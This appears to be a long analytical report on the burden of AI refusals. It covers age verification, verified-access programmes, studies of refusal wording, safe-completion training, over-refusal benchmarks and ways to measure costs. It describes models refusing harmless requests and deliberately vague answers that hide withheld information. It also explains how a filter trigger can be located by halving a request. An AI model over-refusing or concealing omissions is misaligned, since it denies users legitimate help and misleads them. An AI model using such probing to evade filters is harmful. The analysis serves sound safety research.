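Anyone with a consumer ChatGPT account may have to prove their age to lift restrictions. In January 2026, OpenAI began using a model on its consumer plans to estimate whether an account belongs to someone under 18. The model uses signals such as the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, when the user is usually active and how they use the service over time. If it classifies the user as a minor, ChatGPT limits content such as graphic violence, sexual or violent role play and depictions of self-harm. OpenAI also applies these limits when the evidence is unclear.

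An adult the system mistakes for a child can restore the full service by sending Persona a selfie or, in some cases, an identity document. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in September 2025 that asking for ID compromised adults' privacy but was worthwhile. Checking only these adults is less intrusive than demanding a document from every user, since most adults never have to prove their age.

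The announcement of the system gave no error rates, so outsiders couldn't tell how many adults it would affect, but even a small rate could affect a lot of them. Suppose 100 million people use a service and 10 million of them are minors. A system that restricts 90% of the minors and, by mistake, 5% of the adults will restrict 9 million minors and 4.5 million adults, so one in three restricted users is an adult. If the company makes the system more cautious, so that it restricts 98% of the minors and 15% of the adults, it protects another 800,000 minors and restricts another 9 million adults. That could still be the right choice if the restrictions prevent serious harm to children and an adult can lift them in a minute.

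Lifting the restriction will take longer for some adults. Those affected first have to realise that their account is restricted. If ChatGPT refuses to write a violent scene for a novelist, the novelist could blame the ordinary filters and never check the account settings, where OpenAI shows whether the restrictions apply.

The selfie is also least reliable for the people most likely to need it. In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published an evaluation of six programs that estimate age from a face. On a large set of visa photographs, a leading program was wrong by 3.1 years on average. If its errors followed the same bell curve at every age, it would judge about 30% of 20-year-olds to be under 18, but only about one in a thousand 30-year-olds. NIST also found that accuracy varied with region of birth and picture quality, and that errors were almost always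 larger for women's faces. A young woman with a cheap phone camera is therefore more likely than an older man with a good one to need a second form of proof. NIST did not test ChatGPT's process as a whole, so its findings can't show how often this happens with ChatGPT.

The second form of proof is an identity document, which not everybody has. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity, many of them children and most in poorer countries. Others have a document that has expired, or that shows a name they no longer use or a photo that no longer looks like them. For these people, a restriction that most adults could easily lift becomes a lasting one. The same is true of the cyber programmes, since Anthropic accepts only a physical ID, not a photocopy.

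### Sorting by evidence instead of persistence

Verification has an advantage over friction, which favours patient and practised users, including attackers. A check on identity or employment doesn't reward persistence in the same way, and it leaves a record. Anthropic normally requires everyone in its programme to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse, and it can withdraw access from anyone who breaks the rules.

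A developer that can make exceptions can keep its filters strict for everyone else. For example, verified defenders don't have to work under Fable 5.1's filters because Anthropic also offers Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請* makes a similar argument. OpenAI expects verification and its other safeguards to reduce the risk enough to give more defenders access to riskier capabilities, though it doesn't expect verification to prevent all misuse.

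The earlier break-even example can show how much verification might be worth. In that example, blocking all 10,000 flagged requests cost legitimate users $5 for each lost task. Suppose that verified users send 80% of the legitimate requests and 5% of the harmful ones, and that the system still blocks everyone else. Applying for verification costs a user $20 in time and trouble but covers 20 requests, or $1 per request.

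| | Block everyone | Block unless verified |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate tasks lost | 9,900 | 1,980 |
| Cost to legitimate users | $49,500 | $17,820 |
| Harmful attempts stopped | 100 | 95 |

Verification removes nearly two-thirds of the cost to legitimate users and lets through five harmful attempts. Stopping those five by blocking everyone would cost another $31,680, or $6,336 per attempt, which would not be worth it for most fraud or minor hacking.

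The saving depends on people making enough requests affected by the filter to justify applying. With these figures, someone certain of approval gains only if they expect to make more than four such requests, and someone with an even chance needs more than eight. A penetration tester would make that many in a morning. A patient with one question about a virus wouldn't gain from applying, so verification can't replace a classifier that correctly labels the question as harmless.

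The 1,980 lost tasks would mostly come from people without documents, an institution or a government that the company trusts. A developer could report a large fall in the total burden even if the burden on this group did not change. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* offers to subsidise access for nonprofits, critical infrastructure and open-source maintainers, but it does not exempt anyone from the checks.

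Users who can pass the check must still give an identity document and a picture of their face to a company and its contractor, and these could be stolen. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a supplier might have exposed the ID photographs of about 70,000 users, which the supplier had been using to review age appeals. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a sensitive subject may also not want a record that connects the question to a passport. Security staff have a further problem if their prompts are stored, because these can contain a client's passwords. Anthropic lets some organisations in the programme use its models without data retention, but only if they already have an exemption, which an independent researcher is unlikely to have.

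The most serious objection is that the five harmful attempts that get through could do far more harm than the average attempt. Having to show a passport may deter a casual fraudster, but an intelligence service can issue a real one, register a company, wait a year and hire two certified testers. It could meet the small firm's requirements more easily than the self-taught researcher could. Criminals could also bribe an approved employee or take over an approved account. The attackers who pass would therefore tend to be the best organised.

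In the earlier catastrophe example, each attempt has an expected harm of $10,000. Blocking everyone costs $6,336 for each extra attempt it stops, so it would be the better choice. Developers therefore have good reason to keep some requests off limits even to verified users, as Anthropic does with mass destruction of data and physical damage. The argument is even stronger for biological weapons. But it doesn't justify denying Red Team Access to every individual unless individuals who pass the checks are more dangerous than organisations that do. Neither company has published evidence of that.

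## How the wording of a refusal affects people

Most people who are refused never apply for verification. They read a sentence or two and decide what to do next. A company can rewrite those sentences without changing what it blocks, so better wording seems like an easy way to reduce the psychological burden. Researchers have tested how people react to different wordings, but mostly by asking for their opinions.

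### "I can't" and "I won't"

On the website Chatbot Arena, people enter a prompt, see replies from two AI models side by side, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons using a classifier that was trained on 3,500 hand-labelled replies and was right 88% of the time. The classifier distinguished ethical refusals, where the model declines because of safety, law or propriety, from technical refusals, where it lacks the ability or the information, as when someone asks for today's gold price.

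| Reply | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

When the other model gave an ordinary answer, ethical refusals won only 4% of the time and technical refusals won 13%. Pasch suggests that an ethical refusal can feel like a judgement on the user's motives. That is plausible, but the two kinds of refusal mostly follow different requests, and the analysis did not control for topic. For example, someone who asks for the gold price may half expect the model not to know it.

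The wording of refusals may also add to the burden on users. *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’* (Zappavigna, 2025) found that chatbot refusals tend to raise the moral stakes even though they open with an apology.

A developer might therefore want to present an ethical refusal as a technical one. One person interviewed by Tang and colleagues liked that the companion chatbot Replika apologised and said it was still learning how to talk about a topic. This wording probably hurts less than an accusation, but it is misleading if the developer has permanently banned the topic, and the user may keep coming back to check whether the chatbot can discuss it yet.

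About 70% of the ethical refusals in Pasch's data were to prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag, such as requests for jokes or ways to cheat in a video game. Refusals of flagged prompts won slightly more often, 11% of the time compared with 7%. Pasch takes this to mean that people accept a refusal more readily when the request is clearly inappropriate. Another possible reason is that the two models were more likely to both refuse a flagged prompt, leaving the voter no answer to prefer. Ties were also more common for flagged prompts.

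Longer ethical refusals also won more often, by 9 percentage points for each standard deviation of extra length. Pasch recommends giving context, reasons or alternatives. But extra length raised the win rate of replies in general by about 8 points, so voters may have liked long replies of any kind.

### Reasons, alternatives and partial help

Experiments can separate these influences by showing people different replies to the same kind of request. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester et al., 2024) compared four styles of denial in two studies, one on technical limits and one on policy restrictions. Participants found a brief denial with no reason the most frustrating and the least useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked denials that diverted them to something else.

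*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) added partial help to the comparison. In the study, 480 people in the United States rated 3,840 replies on scales from 1 to 7. Each participant received a question and a motive for asking it. For example, someone asking how to recover deleted messages from a phone might be helping a relative or spying on somebody. Many questions were as mild as "How do vaccines work?" GPT-4o had written the replies in advance, and they ranged from a full answer to a flat refusal. The averages below are calculated from the study's published coefficients.

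| Reply | Frustration | Disturbance | Helpfulness | Transparency | Would use again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 2.30 | 1.88 | 5.38 | 5.35 | 5.49 |
| Partial help | 3.41 | 2.14 | 3.96 | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| Refusal with an alternative | 4.57 | 2.98 | 2.59 | 3.58 | 3.24 |
| Refusal with a reason | 4.61 | 3.08 | 2.30 | 4.25 | 3.30 |
| Flat refusal | 5.15 | 3.46 | 1.70 | 2.72 | 2.51 |

A flat refusal raised frustration by 2.85 points compared with a full answer, while partial help raised it by only 1.11. Giving a reason made a refusal seem much more transparent but removed only about a fifth of the added frustration, so people apparently wanted an answer more than an explanation. Ratings of disturbance (feeling hurt or distressed) stayed below the middle of the scale even after a flat refusal.

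These averages combine people with harmless and harmful motives. Zheng and colleagues conclude that those with harmful motives reacted more negatively to refusals, but their coefficients imply the opposite for flat refusals. Their analysis includes a separate term for whether the reply suited the motive. In this experiment, the motive and the type of reply already determine whether the reply was suitable, so the terms only make sense when added together. The totals imply that people with harmless motives were about half a point more frustrated than those with harmful motives after a flat refusal, and that the two groups were almost equally frustrated after partial help.

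Despite these ratings, the nine models that Zheng and colleagues tested offered partial help less often than other kinds of refusal. Reward models, which score replies during training, may be part of the reason. Those in the study often ranked partial help last, and some preferred a flat refusal when the user's motive was harmful.

### Refusals to people in distress

The participants in these experiments asked someone else's questions. In their survey on mental health support, Tang and colleagues asked users and professionals to rate examples of refusals from extremely harmful (1) to extremely helpful (7). Users gave an average rating of 3.64 and professionals 4.07, both close to neutral. Respondents thought the effects would be worse in the short term (3.49) than in the long term (4.07). Most of the examples came from news stories and online discussions, where bad experiences are over-represented,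 so one might have expected lower scores.

The interviews include individual reactions that the average doesn't capture. One woman felt ashamed when a chatbot told her that she had brought up something inappropriate. Another user, who was exploring ritual uses of a prayer, felt insulted when ChatGPT said it couldn't break curses, which she hadn't asked it to do. A professional warned that someone who already felt hopeless might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me".

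Many refusals in this setting end by recommending professional help, and people's reactions to that advice depend partly on whether they can use it. The man who was angry at first but later decided that ChatGPT had been right lives ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. A disabled user was wary of the American crisis line, 988, because it had checked her location before and she feared a police visit. She also found suggestions to take a walk outside distressing. Kinder wording would not make this advice easier for her to follow.

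The professionals mostly supported referrals anyway. They thought that nobody could predict how a person in crisis would interpret a chatbot's reply, and that sending the person to a human was the safest option. The law also limits what companies can change. California requires operators of companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Tang and colleagues worry that such rules encourage standard messages that are easy to defend in court.

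Companies could still explain the referral better. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) examined how 11 chatbots responded when a user with suicidal thoughts turned down outside help up to ten times. Four AI judges read the same sample of 200 replies. Depending on the judge, chatbots acknowledged their limitations in 4% to 14% of replies and cited one as a reason to seek human help in 3% to 12%. The study tested chatbots, not people, so it can't show whether a better explanation would persuade anyone to call.

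### Safe-completion training

OpenAI used to train its models to either answer in full or refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, August 2025) describes the method OpenAI adopted for GPT-5, which is to judge the answer instead of the intent.

One example of the old method's weakness is a question about the electrical circuit needed to set off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave the full calculation when the question read like an engineering exercise, but flatly refused a slightly blunter request for the same information. GPT-5 declined to give specific figures and explained why. It recommended the manufacturer's data and professional standards, and offered a circuit template with the numbers left out.

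In safe-completion training, the model first learns from examples of three kinds of reply: a direct answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal with a brief reason and alternatives. Then it practises, and two reward models score each reply from 0 to 1, one for safety ($s$) and one for helpfulness ($h$). The reward is

$$r = h \times s.$$

Suppose a detailed answer to a risky question scores 1 for helpfulness but 0.2 for safety, giving it a reward of 0.2. A flat refusal that scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets 0.1. General guidance that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets 0.6, so the model learns to give that. A serious violation scores 0 for safety and gets no reward, however helpful it is. The formula still allows some trade-offs near the limit, since a fully helpful answer with a safety score of 0.7 would get a higher reward than the guidance.

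Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. They compared two models that differed only in this part of their training, and compared o3 with GPT-5, which differ in many other ways. GPT-5's replies were safe 9 percentage points more often than o3's on dual-use prompts and 10 points more often on malicious ones. In the controlled pair, the new training also improved safety on dual-use prompts. Helpfulness rose slightly on harmless and dual-use prompts, and on malicious prompts it rose by more than one point on a four-point scale.

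The scoring scale may partly explain why malicious prompts gained most. It gives a flat refusal 1, safety advice 2 and a partial answer or useful alternative 3, so a model could gain a point by adding relevant advice to a refusal. OpenAI also leaned towards labelling prompts as malicious, so some of the gain probably went to legitimate users. But people with plainly harmless requests, who have the strongest claim to an answer, gained little.

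Outside reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy then compared the controlled pair on 2,000 prompts. They judged 90% of the new model's replies safe and 87% of the old one's. They found the new model more helpful 53% of the time and the old one 30%, and rated the rest as ties.

Some legitimate users get less help after the change. A fireworks technician who phrased the question neutrally would have got the complete calculation from o3 but gets only general guidance from GPT-5. The method avoids flat refusals partly by giving less detail to people who used to get everything. That is reasonable if the detail is dangerous, but a count of refusals would not include the lost detail.

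On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the two models in the controlled comparison were equally safe, and the new training raised helpfulness by about half a point. Of GPT-5's unsafe replies on this subject, 14.7% had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Despite these improvements, a developer still has good reason to block the subject outright if one detailed answer could contribute to a catastrophe.

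Saebo and colleagues showed in their cybersecurity tests of GPT-6 Astra that users of later models are still sometimes blocked outright. Safe-completion training shapes what the model writes, so it can't soften a block from a separate filter that stops the model from replying.

### What ratings leave out

The experiments don't show that partial help removes more than half of the burden of a refusal, because none of the participants needed the answers. Zheng and colleagues paid them at the same rate whether or not the chatbot helped. They also assigned the participants' motives, so someone playing a relative who wanted to recover family messages hadn't lost any.

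Votes on Chatbot Arena are an even weaker measure of burden. When one model refuses and the other answers, the voter still gets an answer and loses almost nothing. A 4% win rate for refusals shows that people prefer an answer, but not whether the refusal upset them. Some voters may also have wanted something harmful, and their disappointment is no reason to change a filter.

Ratings can also understate the burden. A study participant who rates a refusal 5 out of 7 for frustration moves on to the next question, but a person who depends on a chatbot for company may think about the refusal all evening. Interviews by Tang and colleagues suggest that this happens, but they spoke to too few people to estimate how often.

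Whether people come back is a more practical test. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, willingness to use the chatbot again fell from 5.49 after a full answer to 2.51 after a flat refusal. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) also measures participants' intention to use an AI system in future. But neither rating shows whether people actually came back. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees turned to Google's Gemini after ChatGPT refused, while others came to accept the refusals. Researchers could check company records for return visits, but a return would not prove that the refusal did no harm, because some people have nowhere else to go.

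A polite refusal still leaves the task undone. If losing an answer costs someone $5 and the unpleasantness is equivalent to another $1, wording that halves the unpleasantness reduces the total from $6 to $5.50. Wording matters more when distress is most of the loss, as it may be for someone seeking emotional support.

### Answers that don't say what is missing

Zheng and colleagues define partial help as a reply that appears cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete, and they wrote these replies without disclosing that anything was missing. Participants rated partial help well below a full answer, so they noticed that they were getting less. But they rated it slightly more transparent than a refusal that openly gave its reason (4.41 compared with 4.25), so they seem not to have realised that information was being withheld on purpose.

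Replacing a flat refusal with a vague answer exchanges a psychological cost for a learning cost. Suppose someone really does want to recover a relative's messages. After a flat refusal, she spends 2 minutes annoyed and 5 minutes finding the answer elsewhere. A vague answer spares her the annoyance, and if she sees at once that it is incomplete, she spends only the 5 minutes. If she doesn't, she may spend half an hour trying to make it work before she looks elsewhere. With these invented figures, the vague answer wastes more time on average if more than one person in 15 fails to notice the gap. Including useful general information would make the vague answer more worthwhile, but the people least likely to notice the gap are probably those who know least about the subject.

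The remedy is to give the partial answer and state what it leaves out. GPT-5 did this with the pyrotechnic circuit, and Yuan and colleagues count transparent refusals as helpful in training. But their test scale gives a partial answer the same score whether or not the model says what it left out, so their results can't show how often GPT-5 says so. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes an experimental method that keeps the refusal explicit and adds an explanation and safe alternatives.

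Telling users that an answer is partial would probably bring back some of the frustration. Zheng and colleagues didn't test a partial answer that stated what was missing, so we don't know how much of the partial answer's advantage came from the information it gave and how much from concealing the refusal. Users who discover the concealment may also begin to doubt complete answers, as with Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research.

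### Whether to give a reason

In *Silenced by Design*, El Touny (2026) describes asking Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an article and a report about the use of AI in the war in Gaza. Copilot refused, citing "blocked content" without explaining who had blocked it or why. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all provided summaries. El Touny argues that an unexplained refusal of public material looks like censorship, and suggests that a warning about graphic content or an age check would have been enough.

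When a refusal includes a reason, people can correct a misunderstanding or object to a bad rule. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) cites research on "blind refusal", in which models decline to help people get round a rule even when it is unjust or absurd. A user who knows which rule the model is applying can at least dispute it. Users can also learn from a reason that they should stop trying, which would have saved programmers on Cursor's forum a lot of time.

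There are reasonable arguments for saying less. A reason that mentions harm can sound like an accusation, especially if the filter has made a mistake. The reason can also be wrong, because a chatbot that didn't make the decision may only be guessing at the cause, even when it gives a more detailed explanation under pressure, as Copilot did with El Touny. Companies may also worry that giving a reason will create legal trouble.

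The most serious concern about explaining refusals is that the explanations help harmful users. Suppose that one of 16 paragraphs in a request triggers a filter. Someone who gets no explanation can delete half of the request, see whether the block remains, and repeat with whichever half contains the trigger. This finds the paragraph in four attempts, which a program could make in seconds. Naming the paragraph would save those attempts, which would help an attacker a good deal if the company bans accounts after two or three blocked requests, but very little if users can try as often as they like. Filters that judge the request as a whole would take longer to probe, so a precise explanation would help an attacker more.

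The available evidence doesn't settle how much giving reasons for a refusal helps. Kireyev's analysis of what people typed after a refusal did not compare refusals with and without reasons. Anthropic's argument that people can probe a visible safeguard applies to any refusal the user can see, so it doesn't show how much more an explanation would reveal.

How much a reason reveals also depends on how specific it is. A thief who asks for software to steal passwords learns almost nothing from being told that the request was flagged as password theft, but the programmer whose assembly-line scheduler set off a cybersecurity filter would learn a lot from the same kind of message. Naming the general category therefore tends to help honest users more than attackers, while naming the exact words or the risk score helps an attacker adjust the next attempt. For biological weapons, where saving an attacker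 even a few attempts could be dangerous, a developer could withhold the details and still say whether rewording might work.

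## Counting the cost of mistaken refusals

A company that rewrites its refusal messages or loosens a filter needs a way to tell whether users are better off. AI developers mostly count how many test prompts a model refuses. Governments have more experience measuring the burden they impose on people, and developers could borrow their methods of estimating the hours people spend on forms and auditing a service step by step.

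### Billions of hours of paperwork

Under the US Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency that wants to put the same questions to ten or more people must first estimate how much of their time it will take. The Congressional Research Service's *Burden and the Paperwork Reduction Act* (2024) gives the formula:

$$\text{burden hours} = \text{respondents} \times \text{responses per year} \times \text{hours per response}.$$

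A form that takes 2 million people half an hour each to fill in once a year adds 1 million burden hours. Reading the instructions and searching for records count towards the time, but anything people would have done anyway does not. The agency sends its estimate to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's office, which decides whether to approve the form.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Tackling the Time Tax* (2024) puts the total time spent on federal paperwork in the 2023 fiscal year at 10.5 billion hours. Almost two-thirds of that came from the Treasury, which collects taxes. By March 2026 the total was 11.6 billion hours, across more than 10,000 forms and documents, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Americans to Spend 11.6 Billion Hours Completing Federal Compliance Forms* (2026).

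The total can rise without forms getting worse. In 2023 it rose by 159 million hours. Agencies' own decisions added only 16 million and new laws added 49 million, while lapsed and discontinued forms took off 77 million. The other 171 million came from adjustments, which agencies make when more people need a form or when they change their estimate of how long it takes. The Social Security Administration's own decisions saved the public 12.5 million hours that year, yet its total rose by 11.2 million because of adjustments. If an AI company published only the total time its users lost to refusals, that figure would also rise as the company gained users, even if its filters were improving.

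The estimates can also be poor. For GAO's *Paperwork Reduction Act* (2018), auditors working for the US Congress examined 200 approval requests from four agencies. Officials who lacked data had relied on their own judgement. One request overestimated the time by more than 12 million hours, and neither the agency nor OMB had noticed. In 113 cases the agency had published the official notice and also consulted people, but only 6 of those consultations concerned the hours. The tax authority did better with its two largest estimates, because it had surveyed taxpayers about the time they spent.

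Young and Mancini (2022), in *Improving Access to Public Benefits Programs Through the Paperwork Reduction Act*, told agencies on OMB's behalf to look beyond the form itself, account more fully for learning costs, and describe any psychological costs in words. They also promised to treat a rise in estimated hours as a success if it came from better analysis. A company that starts counting the burden of its mistaken refusals honestly will look worse than one that doesn't, so AI companies would need a similar promise from their critics.

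The formula still multiplies by the number of responses, so a person who gives up halfway through a form adds nothing to the total, and a form that drives people away can reduce it. An average time also doesn't show who finds the form hardest. Shahab and Lades cite the European Union's carbon market, where taking part costs smaller firms about €2.02 per tonne and larger ones €0.05.

It's hard to say how much burden the law has prevented. Agencies have to justify every form, and some now publish clearer estimates because of GAO's criticism. But the total burden is still growing. The Niskanen Center (2025), a think tank in Washington, argues that most forms attract little useful public comment and that most reviews cost a lot and achieve little.

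### Sludge audits in New South Wales

Sunstein proposed that companies and public bodies regularly audit their own sludge, and the Australian state of New South Wales made these audits routine. Auditors there list every step a person takes to use a service, record the time and money each step requires, and rate its difficulty on scales drawn from behavioural science. The NSW Behavioural Insights Unit's *Making government easier by eliminating ‘sludge’* describes two early results. After an audit of building-trade licences, the licensing office rewrote its messages to applicants, and follow-up enquiries fell by 32%. Changes to a scheme that gives away trees cut the time customers needed by 73%, a saving worth 213 Australian dollars an order, which implies that each order had previously taken about $290 worth of time.

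In their talk *System wide regulatory and customer transformation*, Galassi and Owers reported that the state had completed more than 110 audits. Ten public bodies had audited their complaints procedures together and compared how long people spent at each stage. The times varied widely, so the slower bodies could learn from the faster ones or decide that their own process needed the extra time. At Heritage NSW, which protects historic places, an audit led to automation that cut the time spent processing referrals from local councils by 41 hours. In another audit there, an employee tried to nominate something for the state's heritage register and found the process nearly impossible to follow.

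An audit can also show why people give up, which burden hours don't measure. The OECD's *Reducing friction in public services* describes audits by 16 teams in 14 countries. In Brazil, many people trying to recover their government login, which they needed for more than 4,800 services, gave up near the end. The audit traced this to a notice warning of a 48-hour wait, when the real wait was under 30 minutes. Another team recorded a range of times instead of an average, because elderly people with different disabilities needed very different amounts of time for the same form.

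Most of these results come from the agencies that did the work, and they usually compare a service only with its own past. Auditors can also miss people who never start. Galassi said that agencies sometimes make a form difficult in order to keep out people who don't qualify, and that this "just makes it more difficult for everyone". That may be true of the forms the unit audited, but the application requirement in Indonesia did keep out better-off households. Auditors of a safety filter therefore have to find out whom the friction stops as well as how long it takes.

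An AI company would also have to adapt the method, because its users don't all take the same steps. It could choose 20 ordinary tasks that its filters sometimes block, recruit people with varying experience, and record every step from the first refusal to a usable answer. The Brazilian case suggests examining what the refusal message leads people to expect.

### What over-refusal tests record

AI researchers usually measure mistaken refusals by giving a model harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, and reporting the percentage it refuses. XSTest, the first such test, dates from 2023 and has 250 hand-written prompts. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) recount in *RefusalBench* that OR-Bench expanded the approach to 80,000 prompts, and that its results for 32 models suggested that safer models also refused more harmless requests.

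Both tests are still used. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used parts of them to evaluate a new training method. An AI judge labelled each reply as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and the score was the share of replies labelled as either kind of refusal.

Leading models now do well on XSTest, the older test. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of XSTest prompts but between 15.2% and 45.2% of prompts from FalseReject, a newer collection, so a company could truthfully quote a low or a high figure. The measured rate also depends on what researchers count as a refusal. On a difficult subset of OR-Bench, a separate classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model wrote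 its own refusal to another 6.2%. Counting only written refusals would have missed almost three-quarters of the total.

A refusal rate doesn't show whether a model refuses the right requests. To test this, Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 sets of three biology prompts. Each set describes one task, such as designing a protein that attaches to a target, and only the target changes. In one set the targets are a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium and a bacterial toxin that the US government controls. Across 19 models, refusal rates on the same prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The researchers also calculated a statistic called Youden's J, which here is

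$$J = \text{share of dual-use prompts refused} - \text{share of benign prompts refused}.$$

A model that refuses everything scores 0, and so does one that refuses nothing. Grok 4.20, from xAI, had the best score, 0.787, but ranked only seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at catching the dual-use prompts. Its extra refusals seem to have been of harmless requests, as the programmers on Cursor's forum suspected.

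Even a high score doesn't prove that a model's refusals are correct, because a protein that attaches to a toxin could be the start of an antidote. Refusal rates also depend heavily on the set-up. When Weidener and colleagues reworded the general instruction before 36 of the prompts, the refusal rates of three models from companies other than Anthropic varied by 27 to 87 percentage points. Half of the 18 leading models tended to give partial help with dual-use prompts, which a yes-or-no count doesn't capture.

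*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-point scale, running from a full answer to a reply that scolds the user or ends the conversation. The scale captures partial help but combines how much help the user received with how the reply treated them. A plain refusal scores 3 and a scolding one can score 5, though neither contains an answer.

These tests have been useful for comparing models and have probably pushed companies to fix the silliest refusals. But nobody is waiting for the answers, so there is no lost time or abandoned task to record. The tests also give a prompt that one person a year might send the same weight as a question a million people ask.

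### A measure for each cost

The learning cost starts when the refusal appears and ends when the user has a usable answer or stops trying. A company's logs already record how many messages this took and the time between them, although a long gap may only mean that the user was away.

The average time to success can be misleading. Suppose that 60 out of 100 refused users find a wording that works after 2 minutes, and the other 40 give up. If a clearer refusal message then helps 20 of those 40 succeed after 12 minutes each, the average rises from 2 minutes to 4.5, even though 20 more people have their answer. A better report would give the shares of users who have succeeded, who have given up and who are still trying after five minutes, an hour and a day.

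Some users get past a refusal without learning what caused it. Researchers could survey refused users about why they think the system refused and what they would change, then compare the answers with the category the classifier recorded. The Cursor user who thought that opening a file caused the blocks would probably have answered incorrectly, even if the next attempt had happened to work.

Rewording a request is a learning cost until the user knows what to change, and a compliance cost after that. In practice the two are hard to separate, and counting each minute only once matters more than classifying it correctly. For a verification programme, timing should start when somebody begins an application and stop when a request that the filter used to block goes through. It shouldn't stop at the approval email, because a setting or the wrong account can still cause a refusal. Hours of work and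 days of waiting need separate figures, because most applicants can do other things while they wait, but someone responding to an attack can't.

The company's records don't include eligible people who didn't apply. To find them, researchers could take a random sample from a professional register, or from the people publicly credited with reporting software flaws, and ask whether an AI had refused a request of theirs, whether they had heard of the programme and whether they had applied. This would still miss self-taught researchers with no public record. Recruiting through online courses and forums would reach some of them, but nobody has a complete list to sample from.

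To measure psychological costs, researchers need a validated survey scale, a set of questions that other studies have shown to measure a feeling consistently. It would cover frustration, feeling accused and loss of control. Users should answer it soon after the refusal and again some weeks later, because Tang and colleagues identified five stages in people's experience of refusals, from what they expected beforehand to the aftermath. Researchers could put the same questions to people whose requests failed because of an ordinary technical fault. Comparing the two groups would show how much distress comes from the refusal itself and how much from not getting an answer.

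The survey should also ask about earlier refusals. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* raises the possibility that people see occasional refusals as caution but frequent ones as incompetence. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) describes a refusal repeated word for word as a dead end where the user either escalates or stops interacting.

A company could count how many refused users come back within a week and within a month, and compare them with similar users whom it didn't refuse. These return rates are a useful check on the survey but can't replace it, since some people come back only because they have nowhere else to go. Shahab and Lades mention early attempts to measure the psychological costs of sludge from people's faces. Filming users during a refusal would probably distress them more than the refusal itself.

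### Finding out what the refusal caused

People whose requests are refused differ from other users. They may be doing harder or more sensitive work, and might have given up more often even without the refusals. The best way to account for these differences is to randomly vary the classifier's threshold on topics where even the worst request could do little harm, such as the meaning of blood-test results. The company would keep each user on one threshold for the whole experiment, because if it assigned a threshold to each request separately, someone who tried again might get through by luck.

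Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 users get a strict threshold and another 10,000 a loose one. In the strict group 6% meet a refusal and 90% of all users finish their task. In the loose group 2% meet a refusal and 91.2% finish. The effect of one additional refusal is the difference in finished tasks divided by the difference in refusals:

$$\frac{0.900 - 0.912}{0.06 - 0.02} = -0.3.$$

About three in ten of the additional refusals therefore stopped someone from completing a task. The calculation includes everyone in each group, refused or not, because random assignment makes the whole groups comparable. It assumes that the threshold affects people only through refusals. With groups of this size, the uncertainty range is about 10% to 50%, so a company would need many more users to compare beginners with experts.

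The estimate applies to requests that score between the two thresholds, the ones a developer is deciding about. If the stricter threshold is already in use, the experiment doesn't make anyone worse off. But it can't cover subjects such as virology, where loosening a filter at random would be irresponsible. For those subjects, a company could stagger the release of any new classifier that it already considers safe. If half of its users get the classifier two weeks early, the other half can serve as the comparison group, much like the areas in Deshpande and Li's study whose offices closed later.

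Another experiment could isolate the effect of skill. Researchers would give experienced and inexperienced people the same task, opening request and staged refusal, then measure how long they spend and how many give up. Since everyone meets exactly one refusal at the start, any difference between the groups must come from what happens afterwards. Participants should earn a bonus for finishing, so that giving up costs them money. Experienced people may also differ in age or education, and researchers can't assign experience at random, but they can give a random half of the beginners a ten-minute lesson on how filters work. If far fewer of them give up than the other beginners, the problem is mostly a lack of knowledge that the company could supply.

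Researchers can also do this pairing without participants by writing each request once as a beginner would and once as an expert would, then comparing how often a model refuses. They would need several versions of each, because small differences in phrasing matter. With only one, they could easily mistake an effect of phrasing for an effect of skill. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues used regression to separate the effect of wording from those of the model, the task and the persona. They found that models tended to refuse more when the prompt didn't insist on an answer. With such prompts, Llama 3 8B refused to judge offensiveness 54.64% of the time.

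Neither experiment shows what happens to people who leave. A company could contact a random sample of them and ask whether they finished the task, where, and how much longer it took. It should ask the same of people who left without meeting a refusal, since users also leave for other reasons. The main difficulty is low response rates. If 40% of the people who left reply and half of those found an answer elsewhere, the true share among everyone who left could be anything from 20% to 80%. Paying a small random group enough that nearly all of them reply would narrow the range more than sending the survey to thousands of others.

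### Private requests and disputed mistakes

These measurements require records of what people did after a refusal, and refused requests are more likely than most to concern health, sex or crime. Much of the measurement doesn't require the text of the conversation, so a company can delete it and keep the general topic, the time, the number of attempts and the outcome. It can also ask users how experienced they are instead of guessing from their spelling, and publish figures only for groups large enough to hide any one person.

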